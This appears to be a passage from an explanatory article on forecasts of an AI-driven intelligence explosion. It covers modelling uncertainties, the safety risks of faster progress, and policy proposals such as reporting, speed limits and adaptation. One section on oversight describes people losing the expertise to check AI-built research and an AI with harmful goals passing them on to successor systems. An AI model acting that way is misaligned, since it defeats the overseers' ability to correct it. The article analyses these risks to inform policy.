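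Researchers also disagree more about efficiency than about any other input. The four estimates he averaged range from about 9% a year to more than 200%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined.

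The capability estimate assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that this is wrong. An experienced researcher might need only five minutes to decide that an idea isn't worth testing, so in the model this would be among the first tasks AI takes over. OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of task matters more than its length, and many of its researchers still trust their own judgement over that of agents. If the last tasks that people do are short but very hard, longer time horizons would be little help in predicting when AI could take them over. The sample of task lengths is also small, with only 15 tasks of more than four hours.

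The model also leaves out two of the main uses of compute. It includes the chips that run AI researchers, but not those needed to train new models or run experiments, so it can't include the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied or a long training run. Tadepalli describes it as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a complete account of compute. The model also never lets AI do all the research, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. Strict limits on experiments would make an explosion less likely than in his simulations, while exceptional research judgement could make it more likely.

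### What faster progress means for safety

Progress can be dangerous without being singular or even exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and it stayed at that pace, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. Neither a fixed generation time nor a compute ceiling of 32 times today's speed would rule this out.

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI did all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They use past estimates of the returns to software research, and assume that returns stay as high as in the past and that no other bottleneck slows progress.

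Ord worries most that self-improvement would speed up AI capabilities more than the work that makes them safe. Technical safety research, a company's own deliberation and the public's understanding of what the company was building might all fall behind. Each new model could also be so much stronger than the last that people would never get the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A leading company could move far ahead of a rival only a few months behind it, which would give both a reason to rush.

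The gap between threats and defences would probably be widest where defences depend on physical work. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI, so defences might keep up.

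Oversight could weaken at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level, OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers at today's running costs, while leading companies employ thousands. People who no longer did the research would gradually lose the expertise to spot mistakes in it. Because each system helps to build the next, a single AI with harmful goals could pass them on to all its successors.

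Chan and colleagues also worry that a state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. They also worry that officials who replaced much of their government's staff with AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

Their paper, whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes three kinds of policy. The first is better information. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. This would supply much of the data that Whitfill, Wu and Tadepalli lacked. Independent inspectors could also work inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Ord would add generation times to the reports, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

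The second is the ability to slow progress down. Governments could require adequate safety measures before a company continues, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres and to check that countries are keeping to an agreement. Ord mentions similar options, including enforced pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels of capability and bans on some approaches to self-improvement.

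A speed limit would need a carefully chosen measure of improvement. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but the same progress is exponential on a scale based on their odds of winning. A limit of 10% a month could therefore be strict on one scale and almost meaningless on another.

Tadepalli suggests limiting progress in efficiency, because in his model no explosion can happen without enough of it, however capable AI becomes. To prevent one, the returns would have to fall by only about 6% on his main estimate, but by 60% at the top of his interval. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce without blocking improvements that make AI cheaper for everyone.

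Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such controls to slow down every company except one it favoured, and that delays would postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

The third kind of policy would help society adapt. Governments could write emergency plans for a loss of control or a sudden loss of jobs, pay for better medical defences, and use AI safely to speed up their own work. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the challenges would otherwise arrive too fast for human institutions to handle, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

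Slower growth would leave more of that time. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might surpass people in areas such as mathematics and computer security long before it surpassed them in general. Even AI that was better than people at everything might not transform the world quickly, because scientists would still have to run experiments, and companies to build supply chains and comply with regulations. AI could also speed up safety research. If training runs still took months, people could test the current model before its successor was ready, but only if companies waited for the results.

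But legal, institutional and physical safeguards can also take years to set up. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to start now, before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen.
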